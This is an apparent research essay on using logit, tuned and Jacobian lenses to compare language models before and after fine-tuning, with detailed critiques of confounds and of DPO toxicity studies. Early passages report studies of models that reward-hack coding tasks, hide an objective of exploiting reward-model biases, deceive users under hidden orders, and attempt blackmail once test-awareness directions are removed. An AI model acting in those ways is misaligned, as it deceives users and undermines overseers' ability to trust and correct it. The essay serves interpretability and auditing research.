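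Anthropic's claim that this model's malicious goal is evident in the readings goes further than the evidence, because the words appeared before the reinforcement learning in which the model learned to cheat. They may have come from the documents' subject matter, just as the model that Minder and colleagues studied showed traces of financial advice on unrelated text. However, the words did not appear in readings on prompts unrelated to coding, so the training had tied them to coding requests rather than simply making them more prominent everywhere.

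The second model had a hidden objective. Training had taught it that the reward models used to train assistants have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and had also taught it to satisfy these biases without telling the user. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared in the top 25, even on questions like "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared on any prompt in a baseline model without the hidden objective. The words also did not appear when Gurnee and colleagues applied the logit lens to the misaligned model at the same positions.

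This is good evidence that the Jacobian lens can suggest a hypothesis that the logit lens would miss. It is less clear how often it would suggest a false one. Gurnee and colleagues knew which words to count, but an auditor starting from the full lists would have to pick "reward" and "bias" out of ordinary entries such as "assistant" and "chat". Gurnee and colleagues also report that some readings made no sense to them. The lens can only show single tokens, so a concept like blackmail appears as "black", which is easy to overlook.

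### Whether each checkpoint had its own matrix

A matrix computed from one checkpoint represents the average effect of that checkpoint's later layers. If each checkpoint has its own matrix, the readings can therefore differ even when the hidden states are identical. The same is true of separate tuned lenses.

A small example shows how using the base model's Jacobian for both checkpoints can hide a change made by post-training. The model has two words, "danger" and "pain", and no normalisation. Its middle state is (1, 2), and the unembedding takes the first number as the score for "danger" and the second as the score for "pain". In the base model, the later layers leave the state unchanged, so the Jacobian is the identity matrix and the lens gives "danger" a probability of 27%. Suppose post-training changes only the later layers, which now triple the first number. The post-trained model's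 own Jacobian turns (1, 2) into (3, 2), and the probability of "danger" rises to 73%. With the base model's Jacobian, it stays at 27%.

The 73% is correct in that the same state now makes the model more likely to mention danger, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model had learned to recognise danger by the middle layer.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes "applying the J-lens identically to both" checkpoints, which could mean using the same procedure or the same matrix. Its methods section and appendices don't specify whether the matrix was refitted for each checkpoint or shared. Elsewhere, the paper mentions computing the matrix once per model. This suggests refitting if a base model and its post-trained version count as two models, but that passage isn't about comparing checkpoints.

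Some results depend on this less than others. In the overdose example, the post-trained model's readings changed with the dose. The same matrix produced both readings, so the model's hidden state must have differed between doses in a way the lens could read. It is less certain that the base model's state lacked this information. As with harmful requests, the base model may have encoded the danger in a form the lens missed. A probe fitted to each checkpoint could test this.

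The reward-hacking result has a similar safeguard, because if the refitted matrix had promoted "fake" for every state, the word would also have appeared on prompts unrelated to coding.

The hidden-objective result lacks this safeguard because "reward" and "bias" appeared on every type of prompt. The model's middle states may always have contained these concepts, or its later layers may have become so prone to producing words about reward models that a refitted matrix yielded them even from ordinary states. The logit lens didn't show these words, which fits both explanations. The concepts may have been in a different format at that depth, or the words may have come from the later layers, which the logit lens leaves out.

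Applying each checkpoint's matrix to both checkpoints' states would distinguish these possibilities, as with the four readings from two tuned lenses. If "reward" also appears when the baseline's matrix is applied to the misaligned model's states, the states have changed. If it appears when the misaligned model's matrix is applied to the baseline's states, the later layers have changed.

Refitting also adds noise. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* is a public set of lenses for 24 checkpoints from the stages before post-training. Two lenses for the same checkpoint, each fitted on a different set of 25 documents, had a cosine similarity of 0.987, compared with 0.9735 for two checkpoints 1,814 steps apart late in training. With so few documents, at least, a difference between a base model and its descendant would have to be clearly larger than the noise from refitting to mean much. Gurnee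 and colleagues used 1,000 prompts, which should reduce the noise, although they found that even ten were enough to beat the other lenses.

Plain cosine similarity can also make very different matrices look similar. Layers add to the hidden state, so every Jacobian contains the identity matrix plus whatever the later layers contribute. If two models' contributions to a direction are orthogonal to each other and to that direction, and each is as large as the direction, the cosine similarity is still 0.5, because both results contain the original direction. In *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, the trained Olmo model and a randomly initialised one had a similarity of 0.509. Subtracting the original direction before comparing them reduced this to 0.008.

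Coding errors can also look like effects of training. The same source describes code that mistakenly recorded the state entering a layer instead of the one leaving it. The result still had a similarity of 0.96 to a published lens, and the readings looked plausible. Someone who made this mistake for only one of two checkpoints might well report the difference as an effect of fine-tuning.

### Olmo 3 after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning

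In a study of how Olmo-3-7B-Instruct does addition, Dalton used the same lens matrix for the checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and after the final stage of reinforcement learning. The matrix was fitted to the Olmo 3 base model on 616 pieces of text. If the base model's readout is also used for every checkpoint, any difference between readings must come from the states.

Dalton gave every checkpoint the same written solutions and looked at 30 places where a solution added a carried digit, as in "9 + 1 (carry-over) = 10". At layers 7, 15 and 23 of 32, Dalton measured the distance between two checkpoints' hidden states, as a percentage of the first state's length, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their readings, which is a symmetric variant of the KL divergence.

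Both measures were largest at layer 23, just before the carried digit, and both showed a much larger change from SFT to DPO than from DPO to the final checkpoint. Since drift often builds up towards the output, the peak at layer 23 isn't evidence that training acted there. Dalton also chose places where hiding the text from the model had strongly affected its later predictions, so the 30 cases aren't typical of the solutions overall.

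The training stage with the smaller change in hidden states came with the larger gain in accuracy. When the models reasoned step by step, accuracy fell from 84.1% after SFT to 80.8% after DPO, then rose to 93.1% at the end of training. Each figure covers only the problems that the checkpoint finished, so the sets differ somewhat.

Dalton also tested what happens when each checkpoint uses its own readout after the base model's matrix. The table gives the median rank of the correct next number at layer 23, where 1 is best:

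| Position and readout | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the carried digit, own readout | 1,136 | 33,643 | 49,591 |
| Before the carried digit, base readout | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Before the result, own readout | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Before the result, base readout | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Reading each checkpoint with its own readout could suggest that post-training had almost erased the carried digit from layer 23. With the base readout, the digit is still near the top in every checkpoint. Dalton concludes that a lens from the base model and a post-trained readout can be badly matched at some positions, and uses the base readout for the comparisons.

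The size of the gap is puzzling because the same post-trained readouts work well just before the result. A carry in the addition of two numbers is always 1, so all 30 cases before the carried digit involve the same number. A change that affected the score for "1" could have shifted all of them together, which may explain the gap. The results vary between cases, so a problem with one number would have less effect there. Passing the base model's own states through each post-trained readout would show whether the readout alone can cause the gap.

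One of Dalton's examples shows why it helps to look at margins as well as probabilities. Just before the result in "6+8+1=15", the lens gave 14, the subtotal without the carry, a higher probability than 15 in every checkpoint. The probability of 14 fell from 36.8% in the base model to 3.0% in the final one, but the probability of 15 also fell, from 7.5% to 1.2%. The logit margin of 14 over 15 only shrank from 1.6 to 0.9, so most of the lost probability went to other tokens. Taken alone, the fall in the probability of 14 would make it look as if post-training had almost removed the subtotal.

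Being able to read the carry also doesn't show how the model uses it. Dalton tried to switch the carry inside the SFT and final models, using pairs of problems where the switch should change exactly one digit of the answer. The most elaborate method learned which part of the hidden state to exchange between two problems. It produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for the SFT model and 12.5% for the final one. Directly copying the states of eight tokens never produced it.

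Some of the improvement may be in the reasoning the final model writes. The SFT model answered 89% of a set of problems correctly when it continued from its own reasoning, and 96% when it continued from the final model's. The final model scored 91% with the SFT model's reasoning and 95% with its own. Comparing readings on identical text can't detect this improvement, because every checkpoint receives the same reasoning.

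### Removing the directions behind the words

A word may appear in a reading without affecting the model's behaviour. Researchers can test this by removing the word's direction from the hidden states and checking whether the behaviour changes. Gurnee and colleagues ran this test when they compared Claude Haiku 4.5 before and after a special kind of fine-tuning.

The researchers took 10,000 partly finished tasks, added a question asking the model to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles relevant to the task. They then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In one test, an agent had invented a software bug and the model had to report on its progress. In the other, the model's instructions gave it a professional role with a hidden order to deceive users. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean more dishonesty.

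After fine-tuning, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" had become more prominent in the readings on both tests. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 176 such words in the first test and 63 in the second:

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Same, directions removed | After fine-tuning | Same, directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bugs | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
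| Deceptive roles | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the first test, removing the directions shrank the gap between the two checkpoints from 0.18 to 0.03. In the second, it made both checkpoints more dishonest and shrank the gap only from 0.33 to 0.25. The words in the readings therefore seem to explain about five sixths of the improvement in the first test and about a quarter in the second.

Removing a word's direction may also make the model less likely to write that word, and an honest report may need words like "honestly" or "truth". Dishonesty could then rise because the model writes these words less often, not because its silent reasoning changed. One control would be to block the same words only at the output and see whether dishonesty rises as much.

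The same objection applies to an experiment in which Sonnet 4.5 had an opportunity to blackmail an executive. The model wrote that it was being tested in 71% of runs before directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" were removed, and in 3% afterward. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Perhaps the model behaved worse only because it could no longer write down its suspicion, but there is weak evidence that the removal did more than that. About 52 runs of the unmodified model contained no statement of suspicion, and none of them included blackmail. At the rate seen after the removal, about four of them would have included it.

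Even a clear effect from removing a direction doesn't show which layers training changed. In the example with "danger" and "pain", removing the first number turns the state (1, 2) into (0, 2) in both checkpoints. The final probability of "danger" falls from 27% to 12% in the base model and from 73% to 12% in the descendant. The middle state was the same in both, so the direction matters much more in the descendant only because the later layers changed.

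## Matching prompts, token histories and final predictions

A logit lens comparison between a base model and its fine-tuned version can go wrong if their prompts, generated text or final predictions differ. The prompts may differ because a fine-tuned model usually gets a chat template and a base model gets plain text. The models may then write different answers, so the readings are taken after different text. Fine-tuned models are also often much more confident in their final predictions, which affects any measure that uses the final prediction as a reference.

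All three problems apply to Zhou's finding that predictions settle at later layers in instruction-tuned models, and Zhou tested for each one. The effect mostly remains in these tests, but it is smaller, and in one test it almost disappears.

### Confidence and the convergence gap

The convergence gap, a layer's distance from the same model's final prediction, can grow just because that prediction becomes more confident. Suppose there are only two words, and a middle layer gives them probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) in both checkpoints. If the base model ends at (0.6, 0.4), its gap at that layer is

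0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.02 nats

If the fine-tuned model ends at (0.95, 0.05), its gap is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.05) = 0.83 nats

The second gap is about 40 times as large, although the layer is the same.

Real checkpoints differ enough in confidence to matter. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the branching factor, which is e raised to the average entropy per token, or roughly the number of plausible next words. It was typically two to five times lower in aligned models than in their base models. At the start of an answer it could be ten times lower, for example 1.2 compared with 12.

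Suppose a middle layer spreads its probability evenly over the same 12 words in both models. If the base model's final prediction is identical to that layer's, its gap is zero. If the fine-tuned model's final prediction gives one word 97% and divides the rest equally among the other 11, that prediction has a branching factor of about 1.2, and the gap at the middle layer is 2.93 nats. For comparison, Zhou's main differences between checkpoints range from about 0.4 to 1.2 nats.

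Comparing successive training stages doesn't avoid the problem, because the stage that adds the most confidence varies between models. When Yang and colleagues had OLMo 2 models write stories, SFT lowered the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter model by 42.3% and DPO lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO lowered it more than SFT did, by 25.6% compared with 14.9%. If the convergence gap grew most during SFT in the smaller model and during DPO in the larger one, confidence alone might explain the difference.

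One remedy is endpoint matching, which compares only tokens where the two models' final predictions are similarly confident. Suppose that in both models, the gap at some layer is 0.2 nats on uncertain tokens and 1.0 nats on confident ones. If the base model is confident on 40% of tokens and the fine-tuned model on 80%, their average gaps are 0.52 and 0.84 nats. Matching removes this 0.32-nat difference because the models have the same gap on each kind of token.

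### The chat template

A base model may not be able to use a chat template's special tokens, so giving the template to both models can make the comparison unfair. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), chat-formatted prompts made Qwen3-1.7B-Base produce gibberish, so the base model got plain questions and the instruction-tuned version got the template. The word "philosophy" then appeared in 34% of the tuned model's answers to introspective questions and in under 9% of the base model's. The paper acknowledges that this comparison mixes the effects of post-training and the template, and suggests that showing the base model a few examples in a matching question-and-answer format would be a cleaner test.

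The other option is to prompt the fine-tuned model without the template. *LLM DNA* (2025), which infers from models' answers whether they are related, got 1% to 3% more accurate results this way and describes plain prompts as the fairer basis for comparison. Zhou treats the template as the main condition because developers train and release instruction-tuned models for use with it. I would use plain prompts to study what the new weights do by themselves, and the template to study how the model works in normal use.

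An instruction-tuned model without its template is a rather odd thing to study, though. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, asked eight pairs of models questions about themselves. Averaged over the pairs, the tuned models' middle-layer states without the template were 38% of the way from the base models' states to the tuned models' states with it. (Each condition wrote its own answers, so some of this may reflect different text.) The answers themselves were not always in between:

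| Share of answers that | Base model | Tuned, no template | Tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny or limit the model's inner experience or abilities | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claim feelings or other experiences | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

Instruction tuning would appear to make models almost three times as likely to claim experiences if they were tested only with plain prompts, but would appear to nearly stop such claims if they were tested only with the template. Layer readings could easily depend on prompt format in the same way, and a researcher who tested only one format couldn't tell.

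### The text generated so far

When each model writes its own answer, the readings at token 50 follow a different 49 tokens in each model. That difference can change a model's confidence a lot, even if its weights stay the same. Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a model's context with random tokens and let it continue. In both base and aligned models, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added its own text.

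A few words from an aligned model can have the opposite effect. In another of their experiments, the base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each answer, but whenever its top word had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a single word instead. Most of these substitutions came early, and they made the base model's later predictions much more concentrated. So a base model given the start of an assistant's answer already behaves somewhat like an assistant, at least in its confidence.

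How much two versions differ also depends on the position in the answer. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) used competition maths problems to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The next-token distributions of the two versions differed most near the start of an answer, less in the middle, and slightly more again near the end. An average over whole answers therefore depends on how long the answers are. In Zhou's study, Mistral's base model contributed 1.38 million tokens and its instruction-tuned version 0.50 million, while for Qwen3 4B the tuned version contributed more than the base model.

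Replaying fixed text avoids these differences. The researcher feeds one finished answer to both models token by token and records the layer readings at each position, without letting either model choose the next token. Both models therefore receive the same tokens at the same positions. But if one of the two models generated the answer, that model is processing its own output while the other is processing text it didn't generate.

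### Zhou's comparison of six pairs

Zhou compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models: Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B v0.3, OLMo 2 7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In the main comparison, the base models got plain prompts, the tuned models got prompts in their chat templates, and each model continued with its own generated text.

To check whether the later settling was only a difference in confidence, Zhou matched tokens on the final prediction's top-word probability, its entropy, and the margin between its top two words. The matching kept at least 79.6% of the tokens, and the largest remaining difference across these properties was only 0.057 standard deviations. The tuned models still had the extra late-layer gap mentioned earlier, at 0.425 nats with the plain lens and 0.762 nats with tuned lenses.

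This is good evidence that confidence isn't the whole explanation. But when each model generates its own text, matched tokens can come from different contexts. The base model might assign 95% probability to the end of a place name, and the tuned model might assign 95% to "happy" in "I'm happy to help". Middle layers may well process these cases differently for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning.

Matching may also remove part of the effect of fine-tuning. If fine-tuning made the late layers sharpen every prediction, the tuned model's higher final confidence would result from a real change in those layers. Readers interested in whether the late layers change predictions more after fine-tuning may therefore prefer the unmatched figure. The matched figure is better for checking whether the middle layers' predictions changed.

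Zhou also compared models reading the same text, using two measures that don't refer to the final prediction. One is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the readings of neighbouring layers, which shows how much the prediction changes from one layer to the next. The other counts how often the top word changes in the remaining layers. On both measures, the tuned models' predictions kept changing until later layers.

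The first measure partly depends on confidence. A model that starts at (0.5, 0.5) has to change its reading more to reach (0.95, 0.05) than to reach (0.6, 0.4), so its neighbouring layers will probably differ more. Counting changes of the top word largely avoids this, because a word can go from 60% to 95% while remaining the top word. However, two words with almost equal probabilities can swap places several times, raising the count even though their probabilities barely change.

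### Replaying the same text

For four of the pairs, Zhou also took answers that the tuned models had written with their templates and replayed them through three conditions: the base model with a plain prompt, the tuned model with its template, and the tuned model with a plain prompt. Zhou then did the same with text written by the base models. The table gives the extra late-layer gap of the tuned model over the base model, in nats, with the plain logit lens:

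| Who wrote the text | Prompt given to the tuned model | Same positions | Matched on final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | Template | +1.181 | +0.548 |
| Tuned model | Plain | +0.549 | +0.202 |
| Base model | Template | +0.610 | +0.025 |
| Base model | Plain | +0.429 | +0.012 |

On the tuned models' text, the extra gap is 1.181 nats with the template and 0.549 without it. The other 0.632 nats, slightly more than half, come from adding the template without changing the weights. So a study that gives the template only to the tuned model, as most would, could attribute to the new weights more than twice the gap they produce with a plain prompt.

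This split has the same weakness as the earlier one between readout and state, because it also depends on the order of the changes. Zhou changed the weights first and the template second. Reversing the order would mean using a chat template with a base model, and the gibberish from Qwen3-1.7B-Base suggests that its readings might not mean much.

Matching on the final prediction roughly halves the total, from 1.181 to 0.548 nats. For the tuned model with a plain prompt, 0.202 nats remain (interval 0.158 to 0.247), which is clearly above zero but only about a sixth of 1.181.

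The study's results are weakest on the base models' text. Without matching, the tuned models still have the larger gap, although the intervals are wide (0.135 to 1.079 with the template). With matching, the effect is 0.025 nats, with an interval from −0.183 to +0.233, so the true effect could be zero or about as large as the smallest matched effect on the tuned models' text.

On plain prompts, the matched effect is 0.012 nats, with an interval of −0.040 to +0.064. This interval doesn't overlap with the one for the tuned models' text, so the difference between the two kinds of text looks real rather than due to measurement noise.

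However, the largest difference in a matched property after matching was 0.155 standard deviations, above the limit Zhou had set in advance. An imbalance of that size could push the estimate either way. Zhou uses the base-text results only as weak support for the direction of the effect, which seems right for the unmatched figures, but the matched figures don't really support that direction.

One possible explanation is that a model's convergence gap is larger on text it wrote itself. If this adds the same amount to either model's gap, then with the template, the effect of tuning would be about 0.29 nats, the average of 0.548 and 0.025, and writing the text would add about 0.26. With plain prompts, the figures are 0.11 and 0.10. This calculation is rough, and nobody has shown that the two amounts are equal. But it suggests that researchers should replay both models' text, or text from a third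 source, before reporting the size of such an effect.

Some differences between checkpoints don't depend on which model generated the text. In a separate study, Zhou swapped early and late layers between checkpoints and found that the interaction between early and late layers was +1.51 logits on text from the tuned models and +1.49 on text from the base models. The study covered only positions where the two models predicted different next tokens, so its results are weak evidence about the average token.

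### Exchanging the late MLP blocks

Zhou then tried to find out which part of the network delays the settling. In the five pairs other than DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Zhou copied the MLP blocks of a range of layers from one checkpoint into the other, gave both versions the same text, and measured the change in the convergence gap over the last 20% of the layers. (DeepSeek's model routes each token to a few of many MLP blocks, so exchanging them would mean something different.)

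The late range of layers had a larger effect than the early or middle range. It covered about the last 40% of the layers, for example the last 13 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Putting the tuned model's late MLP blocks into the base model raised the gap by 0.34 nats on average, and putting the base model's late blocks into the tuned model lowered it by 0.51. The direction was the same in all five pairs, but Gemma and Qwen contributed almost three quarters of the total reduction, and the reduction in OLMo 2 was only 0.14 nats.

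To check whether any disturbance of the late layers would increase the gap, Zhou added random changes of matched size. These raised it by 0.003 nats, compared with 0.327 for the real MLP blocks in the same test. The late MLP blocks therefore contain something specific that widens the gap.

The tuned model's larger gap could still reflect greater confidence in its final predictions. The gap measures the distance between a layer's reading and the model's final output, and the new blocks change both. If the tuned model's late blocks mostly sharpen the final prediction, they would increase the gap at layers just before the end even if those layers' predictions were no less advanced. The control can't rule this out because random changes wouldn't be expected to sharpen predictions. Matching the modified and unmodified models on their final predictions would be a better test.

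Zhou also repeated the exchange with six overlapping ranges, using 600 prompts and replaying 128 tokens for each. This narrows the claim considerably:

| Layers whose MLP blocks Zhou exchanged | Tuned blocks into base model | Base blocks into tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| A range just before the late ones | −0.001 | −0.384 |
| All late layers | +0.070 | −0.625 |
| First half of the late layers | +0.008 | −0.352 |
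| Centre half of the late layers | +0.022 | −0.352 |
| Last half of the late layers | +0.050 | −0.443 |
| Last quarter | +0.033 | −0.347 |

Adding all the tuned late blocks to the base model now raised the gap by only 0.070 nats, a fifth of the original figure, and the interval (−0.048 to +0.189) includes zero. The gap in the tuned model still fell by 0.625 nats (interval 0.201 to 1.076). But replacing the blocks just before the late layers also lowered the gap by 0.384 nats, so the effect isn't confined to the late blocks.

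The tuned model seems to need its own MLP blocks in much of the upper network to settle as late as it does. It is much less clear that giving these blocks to a base model is enough to make it settle late. Zhou similarly concludes only that the late MLP blocks are the strongest of the tested influences when swaps in both directions are considered.

Zhou tested whether the exchange affects behaviour in one model, Gemma 3 4B, chosen in advance because it had shown a strong effect. Giving the tuned model the base model's late MLP blocks lowered its answers' average score for sounding like an assistant from 4.73 to 3.93, and the unmodified model's answers won 95% of direct comparisons. The share of answers that followed formatting instructions fell from 57% to 41%.

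Accuracy didn't clearly change. The modified model got two fewer of 60 multiple-choice questions right but three more of 40 reasoning problems. So the late blocks seem to affect Gemma's style more than its knowledge, although these tests are too small to detect modest changes in accuracy. The results also don't show that late settling causes the assistant style. Replacing the blocks changed both, but the same weights could produce each independently. Zhou presents Gemma as a plausibility check, and adding tuned blocks to the base models gave noisier results across the five pairs.

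### What "settles later" means

"Settles later" means that, at a given layer, a tuned model's lens reading is farther from its own final prediction than the base model's reading is from its own. A late drop in this gap can mean that the model computed its answer late, put an earlier answer into the output format late, or became more confident late. The measurements therefore don't establish that the tuned model reaches its answer later. Models B and D, the invented pair with swapped coordinates, had very different gaps at the same layer although their outputs were identical.

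Late settling doesn't mean that a model uses more computation per token either, since every token normally goes through all the layers. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) nevertheless treats it as a measure of thinking effort. It defines a token's settling depth as the first layer where the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the final distribution falls below a threshold, and measures the share of tokens that settle in the deepest layers. It adds that there is nothing wrong with tokens that settle early. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that late-settling tokens are too common to tell us much by themselves, and combines them with a separate measure of which tokens matter for the answer.

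Confidence still affects the comparison when a threshold is used. Suppose a layer's distribution is (0.5, 0.5) in two models, whose final distributions are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.95, 0.05). The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the layer and the final distribution is 0.005 nats in the first model and 0.142 nats in the second, so with a threshold of 0.1 nats, the prediction has settled only in the first. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* sets a different threshold for each architecture, which is sensible for unrelated models. For a base model and its descendant, separate thresholds could create or hide a difference in depth.

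### Evidence from other studies

The closest independent support comes from research on early exit, which saves computation by stopping at a middle layer once the prediction is good enough. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the logits at each layer with the final logits in base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-4B. In the post-trained versions, the logits generally came close to their final values at later layers than in the base model.

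Wei and colleagues studied only one model family and didn't match the final predictions. But they used cosine similarity, which stays the same if a model multiplies all its final logits by 1.5. A simple increase in confidence therefore can't explain their result, so it supports Zhou's.

Cosine similarity has a different flaw, because adding the same number to every logit changes the similarity but not the probabilities. The logits (1, −1) and (−1, 1) rank two words in opposite orders and have a similarity of −1. Adding 10 to each logit gives (11, 9) and (9, 11), which produce the same probabilities as before but have a similarity of 0.98.

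This may be part of the reason two studies disagree about gpt-oss-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Wei and colleagues found that its logits resembled the final ones from early on and rated it the most suitable for early exit of the six models in their main accuracy tests. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, recorded the layer after which the top word no longer changed, and gpt-oss-20B settled later than any of the other five models. These results can both be right, because the logits as a whole may change little while the top words keep changing. Wei and colleagues also saw the model's top ten words fluctuate between layers.

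Hu's results also seem to fit Zhou's at first sight. In Llama-3.1-8B, the only base model of the six, 33% of tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. More than half did in each of the five post-trained models, including 85% in gpt-oss-20B. Every model got plain text, so the chat template can't explain the difference.

Differences in the generated text can explain at least part of the difference in how early the models' predictions settle. Llama-3.1-8B fell into a loop and used only 45 different tokens in a passage of 2,048, while a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on the same base used 311. A loop is easy to continue, so its next word may be obvious at an earlier layer. gpt-oss-20B also repeated itself heavily on one prompt without settling early, but its architecture is very different. Replaying the distilled model's text through Llama-3.1-8B would be a simple way to test how much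 the loop mattered.

More training of any kind might also delay settling. Wei and colleagues followed Pythia-12B through pretraining and found that its middle layers came to resemble the final output less, and that most of the similarity appeared near the end of the network. If this trend continues after pretraining, a model trained for longer would settle later, whether or not it had learned to be an assistant. Comparing a tuned model with a base model that had continued pretraining for the same number of steps would separate the effect of learning to be an assistant from the effect of longer training.

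The effect may also depend on model size. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the logit lens to follow the probability of the answer through the layers. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 showed a stronger late rise at 32 billion parameters, but the difference was much smaller at 7 billion. Five of Zhou's six pairs have between 4 and 8 billion parameters, so the delay could be larger in bigger models. However, models distilled on long reasoning texts are trained quite differently from ordinary chat models, so the same pattern may not hold for chat models.

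## What layer readings showed about toxicity and sycophancy training

The best-known use of the logit lens to compare a model before and after preference training is Lee and colleagues' 2024 toxicity study. Its main model, GPT-2 medium, was already old at the time. Later work has largely replaced the study's explanation of how DPO made the model less toxic. Researchers have since used more direct methods and newer models to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

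### One swear word in GPT-2

Lee and colleagues generated 24,576 training pairs, each made up of an ordinary and a toxic continuation of a prompt taken from Wikipedia. They then used DPO to train GPT-2 to prefer the ordinary continuations, and training converged after about 6,700 pairs.

In the lens curves described earlier, the MLP layers promoted one swear word far less after DPO. Lee and colleagues could separate the MLPs' effect from that of attention because they read the hidden state twice in each layer, once after attention and once after the MLP. Their 295 prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that tend to lead to offensive completions.

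The choice of prompts exaggerates the drop. The swear word was the original model's top prediction on every prompt, so almost any change to the model would lower the average, probably even fine-tuning on unrelated text. Better evidence that DPO worked comes from 1,199 other difficult prompts, on which an automatic toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. In all three examples the paper prints, the swear word was still among the top five predictions after DPO.

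The curves don't show why the MLP layers promoted the word less. An MLP layer in GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons. Each neuron has a key vector k, which determines how strongly it responds to the state x, and a value vector v, which it adds to the state:

MLP(x) = Σ m_i v_i, where m_i = σ(k_i · x)

Here σ is the activation function and m_i is the neuron's activation. Suppose that before DPO, a neuron with activation 2 and value vector (3, 0) adds (6, 0) to the state, and after DPO the layer adds only (1.5, 0). The activation may have fallen to 0.5, the value vector may have shrunk to (0.75, 0), or another neuron may now add (−4.5, 0). The lens reading is the same in all three cases.

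### What the weights and activations added

To find neurons that promote toxic words, Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments from the last layer's states, then picked the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe's direction. When they decoded these vectors with the unembedding, many gave lists of insults or swear words.

DPO had barely changed these vectors or any other weights: every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The unembedding changed most, but still very little, so its change probably explains little of the drop in the curves. But the most toxic neurons had become less active. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO leaves the toxic neurons in place and moves the hidden state so that it no longer triggers them.

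They traced this movement to tiny changes in many earlier neurons. GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive neuron a small negative activation instead of zero, so a change in its value vector moves the state in the opposite direction. If 2,000 inactive neurons each have an activation of −0.1, and training changes each value vector by −0.01 along some direction, together they move the state by 2,000 × (−0.1) × (−0.01) = 2 in that direction. The lens curves therefore differ most at the layers that promote the word, although much of the cause lies in earlier layers.

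When Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by 10, the toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about where it was before DPO. In Llama-2-7B, where DPO had turned the toxic neurons down through a gating mechanism, similar changes restored only about a third to a half of the lost toxicity.

These results show that the trained model can still produce toxic text through those neurons. But a tenfold increase does much more than undo the effect of DPO, so the results don't establish that reducing the neurons' activation made the model less toxic.

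### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested that directly. (Andrew Lee, the first author of the original study, was one of them.) They set the toxic neurons' activations in the original model to their average values after DPO, left everything else alone, and measured how much of DPO's effect this reproduced. They did this in GPT-2 medium and three newer models:

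| | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Toxicity after DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Original model with 256 toxic neurons changed | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's effect | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Share from neurons that decode to toxic words | 19.7% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

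The last row is the most relevant to the logit lens because it covers only the neurons a researcher would find by decoding weights, those whose value vectors have a toxic word among their top ten tokens. These neurons explain a fifth of the effect in GPT-2 but almost none of it in the newer models. The share depends on the method. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, which switched off the most toxic neurons, reported a share of 31.8%.

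Yang, Sondej and colleagues found that DPO had instead shifted activations slightly across all MLP neurons. Neurons that write towards the toxic direction tended to become less active, and those that write away from it tended to become more active. Both kinds include neurons with positive and negative activations, which gives four groups. When the researchers changed all four groups in the original model, toxicity fell to between 0.138 and 0.278, close to DPO's results or below them.

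That test is somewhat circular, because the four groups contain exactly the neurons whose changes reduced toxicity by the researchers' measure. The other 42% to 48% of neurons had changed in ways that increased toxicity. A second experiment avoids this problem by using no information from the trained model. The researchers changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by only 1% each, up if the neuron's output points away from toxicity and down if it points towards it. In Llama-3.1-8B, toxicity fell to 0.241, the same as with DPO, but the text quality score fell more.

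Lee and colleagues had already said that the changes were spread over many neurons, so the dispute is about what the changes do. In their account of GPT-2, the many small changes work by keeping the activations of a few toxic neurons low. In the later account, most of the changes reduce toxicity directly. On that account, the main cause in the example above would be other neurons adding something like (−4.5, 0). The lens curves fit both accounts equally well.

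*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) also supports the idea that DPO's changes are spread out. The paper introduces a method whose changes are concentrated in deep layers and on the toxic tokens, while DPO's changes were smaller and covered more tokens and layers.

### New and amplified mechanisms

The toxicity study examined how training removes a behaviour. When training strengthens a behaviour instead, it may have built a new mechanism or amplified one that the base model already had. A layer reading alone can't show which, because it depends only on the total in the hidden state, not on which parts of the model contributed to it.
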